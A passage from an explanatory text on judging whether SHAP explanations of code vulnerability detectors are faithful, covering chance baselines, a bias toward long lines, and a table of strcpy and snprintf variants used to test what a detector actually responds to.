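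Suneja and colleagues' experiment suggests this is a practical concern, because their best detector still reported a flaw in many programs after cuts had removed it. An explanation that gave the flawed line all the credit in the original versions of those programs would match the answer key perfectly but be wrong about the detector.

Success rates also need a comparison with chance. If 3 of a function's 20 lines are faulty, five lines picked at random will include at least one of them 60% of the time. Adding up the token scores in each line also favors long lines. If faulty lines tend to be long, a researcher could mistake this bias for skill at finding faults.

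This may not matter to a programmer looking for a bug. If the highlighted line is the faulty one, she can fix it regardless of how the detector reached its prediction. She would mostly want to know whether SHAP finds faults more often than a tool that needs less computation.

To test faithfulness with the same data, a researcher can change the faulty line and see how the detector responds:

| Third line of `copy` | Can it overflow? | Detector that recognizes the overflow | Detector that looks for `strcpy` |
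|---|---|---|---|
| `strcpy(buf, src);` | Yes | Flaw | Flaw |
| `snprintf(buf, sizeof buf, "%s", src);` | No | Safe | Safe |
| `strcpy(buf, "ok");` | No | Safe | Flaw |

If the detector still reports a flaw after the switch to `snprintf`, its output didn't depend on the faulty line in that comparison, and a high score for the line needs another explanation. If the output changes to "safe", the line mattered, but the detector may only have been responding to the word `strcpy`. Running the detector on the third version can show whether it relies only on that word, but a line-level SHAP score can't, because it would correctly put the same line first either way.
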